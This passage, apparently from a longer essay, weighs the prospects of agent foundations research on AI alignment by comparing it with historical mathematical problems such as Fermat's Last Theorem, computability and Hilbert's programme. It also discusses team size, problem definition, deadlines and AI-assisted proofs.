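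The estimate that less than a tenth of the work is done deserves less weight, and the commenter was unsure that measuring progress this way makes sense. In 1984 nobody could have said how much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already existed, and Hilbert thought he had nearly finished a consistency proof that turned out to be impossible.

### Rare genius and large groups

Another participant in the discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* thought the effort had been too small. In this participant's view, substantial progress on deep technical problems typically comes from geniuses of a kind that appear only a few times in a generation, from large groups of researchers, or from both. The participant thought at most half a dozen such geniuses are alive today, each of whom has created or greatly advanced a whole field.

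By this standard, agent foundations has had neither. The commenter admires Garrabrant but would want another dozen people of his ability at each of a dozen universities. Those 144 people would take a little over three months to put in as many person-years as MIRI's publicly visible researchers did in the decade to 2021.

One person replied that even that may be far too few. They consider a thorough understanding of minds much harder than anything people have achieved so far, and suggested that it might take many hundreds of geniuses, though they admitted inventing the number. They also called logical induction a brilliant insight but doubted that it helps much with aligning AI. The advocate of larger groups objected that this changes the standard after the fact, because logical induction addresses a question that researchers had called critical from the start.

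The classification of finite simple groups supports the claim about genius and numbers, since it took about a hundred people, several of them exceptional. The definition of computability fits the claim less well. Fewer than twenty people contributed to solving the decision problem. Gödel was the most celebrated of them, but the definition that satisfied him came from Turing, who was 23 and had published almost nothing.

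People now call Turing a genius largely because of that paper, which makes the claim hard to test. If solving a famous problem is enough to make someone a genius, then every famous problem that has been solved was solved by a genius. A fair test would use reputations from before the solution. Kolmogorov would pass, since he was already a leading figure in probability by 1933, and Turing would fail. Wiles was an established number theorist in 1986, but few people would have ranked him among the half-dozen best mathematicians alive.

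Talent and a large number of researchers are also not enough by themselves to solve a problem. Hilbert and von Neumann both worked on Hilbert's programme, but its goal was impossible. Many researchers have worked on P versus NP for decades, and it is still open.

A commenter on *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* uses Wiles to argue for collaboration. Wiles relied on papers that others published while he was working, and Taylor helped him repair the proof. The commenter concludes that a less possessive Wiles would have finished a couple of years sooner, but this is a guess. The repair took about a year, and the idea behind it came to Wiles himself when he returned to an approach he had abandoned.

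Small groups in close contact may be a third route. *'small groups' directory* lists competitive, close-knit circles that had surprisingly large effects, often by finding things earlier generations had missed. Church and his students at Princeton would fit the description. MIRI was organized similarly, and Soares expected breakthroughs from a group of this kind. But a list of successful circles can't show how often small groups succeed, because it leaves out the ones that achieved nothing.

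Resolution may soon try using a large group for agent foundations. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people, though only some of them would work on the subject. Ngo reports in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him an agent foundations job in 2026 and later withdrew the offer for reasons unrelated to the research. Unlike Gorenstein's hundred mathematicians, a large agent foundations team would start without agreed definitions, so it would need another way to divide the work.

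### Naming the problem

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, agent foundations has no agreed statement of its problem. Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that researchers are still confused about how to name this one.

Soares gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not have taken over the world, partly because it reasoned only about a chessboard. A dangerous AI would have to reason about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Reasoning about the real world can't require a correct description of it, since ancient people reasoned well without knowing that the world obeys physical equations. A hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits seems to count as a model of the world and a chessboard does not, but Soares can't say exactly why.

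One can reply that problems of definition always begin like this, and that mathematicians solved two of them in 19 and 33 years. But Turing's problem was easier, because his definition had to cover only a clerk who follows fixed rules, so he could leave out how minds develop over time. Agent foundations has to include this, since it is supposed to cover machines that learn and rebuild themselves.

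*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". A formal agent with a fixed goal and a fixed way of choosing actions may look stable, but real minds sometimes do more than add data to existing hypotheses. They change what had seemed fundamental to them. If this is right, a theory could be correct about every agent it describes and still not apply to the agents that matter.

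### Recognizing an answer

Even a good answer might be hard to recognize. Soares concedes that abstract arguments are the main evidence of progress in deconfusion, and that practical demonstrations support them only weakly.

Logicians had no decisive test for a definition of computability either. They relied on Turing's analysis and on the agreement between independent definitions. Researchers in agent foundations could look for the same two kinds of evidence. But Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth have mostly worked on different questions, so their theories can't yet confirm one another as Church's and Turing's definitions did.

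Agent foundations also lacks experiments. Pure mathematicians don't need them, because a proof settles the matter. But a theorem in agent foundations can be correct about its model and not apply to real machines, and the researchers may have no way to notice. Some critics compare the field to string theory, where physicists still argue over whether beautiful mathematics without a decisive experiment is worth funding. The precedents MIRI cites don't help with the lack of experiments, because Faraday had laboratory results to guide him and Archimedes could compare a calculated volume with a real solid.

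MIRI tried to get more contact with working systems. Its 2018 plan was to build software that would test its researchers' intuitions, but Soares later judged this engineering-heavy push to have largely failed. Such contact is easier now because researchers can try out a proposed definition of "goal" on many general-purpose AI agents, none of which existed in 2014. They could easily reject a definition that gave absurd answers for all of these agents, but one that fitted them all might still fail for more capable machines.

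### The deadline

Agent foundations can make advanced AI safer only if its results arrive in time to influence how people build it, whereas nobody needed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a particular date. In 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that human-level AI was nine years away. At the historical rates, mathematicians have a 5 to 9 percent chance of settling any one famous conjecture in nine years.

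The deadline is uncertain, however. Governments might delay the most advanced systems, and methods that control the first human-level AI could fail on much more capable successors. In either case, a theory that arrived late could still be useful, which is some reason to continue the work but not to rely on it alone.

### The chance that the goal is impossible

Agent foundations could turn out to have an unreachable goal, as Hilbert's programme did. The commenter who wanted far more researchers admitted this in the discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. The commenter wrote that if the whole world had worked on Russell and Whitehead's project of systematizing mathematics, people might have reached Gödel's theorem sooner but would probably have wasted more time.

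The history supports both parts of this remark. Gödel found his theorem while working on part of Hilbert's programme, so if more people had worked on the programme, someone might have noticed the obstacle earlier. But one person was enough to find it, and the rest would have been working towards a complete system that cannot exist.

Some people in a field in this position should therefore try to prove that its goals are impossible. Agent foundations already has a few results of this kind, including the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

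There is also an argument, which Soares lists among MIRI's contributions, that the goal is possible, at least in principle. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI that chooses actions by their consequences would have a similar reason to keep its goals, so an AI with good goals could remain safe while it improved itself. The argument doesn't show that people can define good goals or check that a machine has them, and it doesn't remove the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

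### What failure says about talent

Several participants in the LessWrong discussion think the problem needs more capable people than have ever worked on it, so they want to raise human intelligence first. A long run without success is weak evidence for this. Suppose an exceptional team has a 90 percent chance of failing to solve a problem within 12 years, and an ordinary team has a 95 percent chance. Someone who began with even odds about which kind of team was at work would, after 12 years of failure, be only 51 percent confident that it was the ordinary one.

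The same example also shows why the opposite conclusion doesn't follow. The exceptional team is twice as likely to succeed, even though it usually fails. When gifted people have failed for decades to solve a problem, people who are even more gifted might do much better.

Comparing people who had the same tools is more informative. In 1847 Lamé and Kummer both knew the same approach to Fermat's Last Theorem, but Kummer had seen the flaw that Lamé missed. With better judgement, Kummer obtained a large partial result, but he could not prove the full theorem because the proof depended on mathematics from the following century.

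A larger test came in 2026, when AI systems helped to settle within months a number of problems, many of which able people had failed to solve for decades. Evidently the long record of human failure had not meant that a stronger problem-solver would fail too. The test is an imperfect guide to what raising human intelligence would do, because AI systems are also faster and more widely read than any brilliant person. It also covers only problems with exact statements.

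Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, doubts that differences between people reveal much about what matters in intelligence. He thinks nearly all children have nearly all of what matters, because every child builds an understanding of the world. On this view, the ability to form new concepts is what matters most for solving a problem of definition, and people who excel at proofs may not have unusually much of that ability.

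### If machines supply the proofs

In early 2025 Benson-Tilsen argued that AI looks more capable than it is, because companies train it on short tasks with clear, measurable results. He said several things would impress him, including an AI that came up by itself with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those human mathematicians invent.

The proofs of autumn 2026 partly meet this standard. The central construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was unlike anything specialists had considered. But it is too early to tell whether it will become a concept that mathematicians use elsewhere, as they use groups or Turing machines, because people are still learning to read these proofs.

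Benson-Tilsen also gives a reason faster proofs might help less than hoped. Suppose a computer program spends half its running time on one task and a quarter on each of two others. Making the first task almost instant doubles the program's speed, but speeding up that task any further achieves practically nothing. Likewise, if agent foundations researchers spent a fifth of their time on proofs and the rest looking for good definitions, instant proofs would make the field only 25 percent faster.

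Proofs often help people choose definitions, contrary to what that calculation assumes. Ackermann's 1928 proof showed that the primitive recursive functions were too narrow to define computability. Ville's theorem exposed a weakness in von Mises's definition of a random sequence. A researcher with a machine that finds such proofs in hours could learn why a definition fails on the day they propose it. That would speed up the search for definitions too, perhaps by a great deal.

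The history of computability suggests a limit to this kind of help. A theorem-proving machine could have shown sooner that the two definitions of computability available at Princeton were equivalent, but that result did not convince Gödel that they were correct. He was convinced by Turing's analysis of a clerk, which is an argument about what people can do when they calculate. Lean could have checked every theorem in Turing's paper, but someone would still have had to judge whether the clerk was a fair picture of calculation. Today's AI models have done poorly at choosing the better of two research proposals, which is the nearest equivalent to that judgment that anyone has measured.
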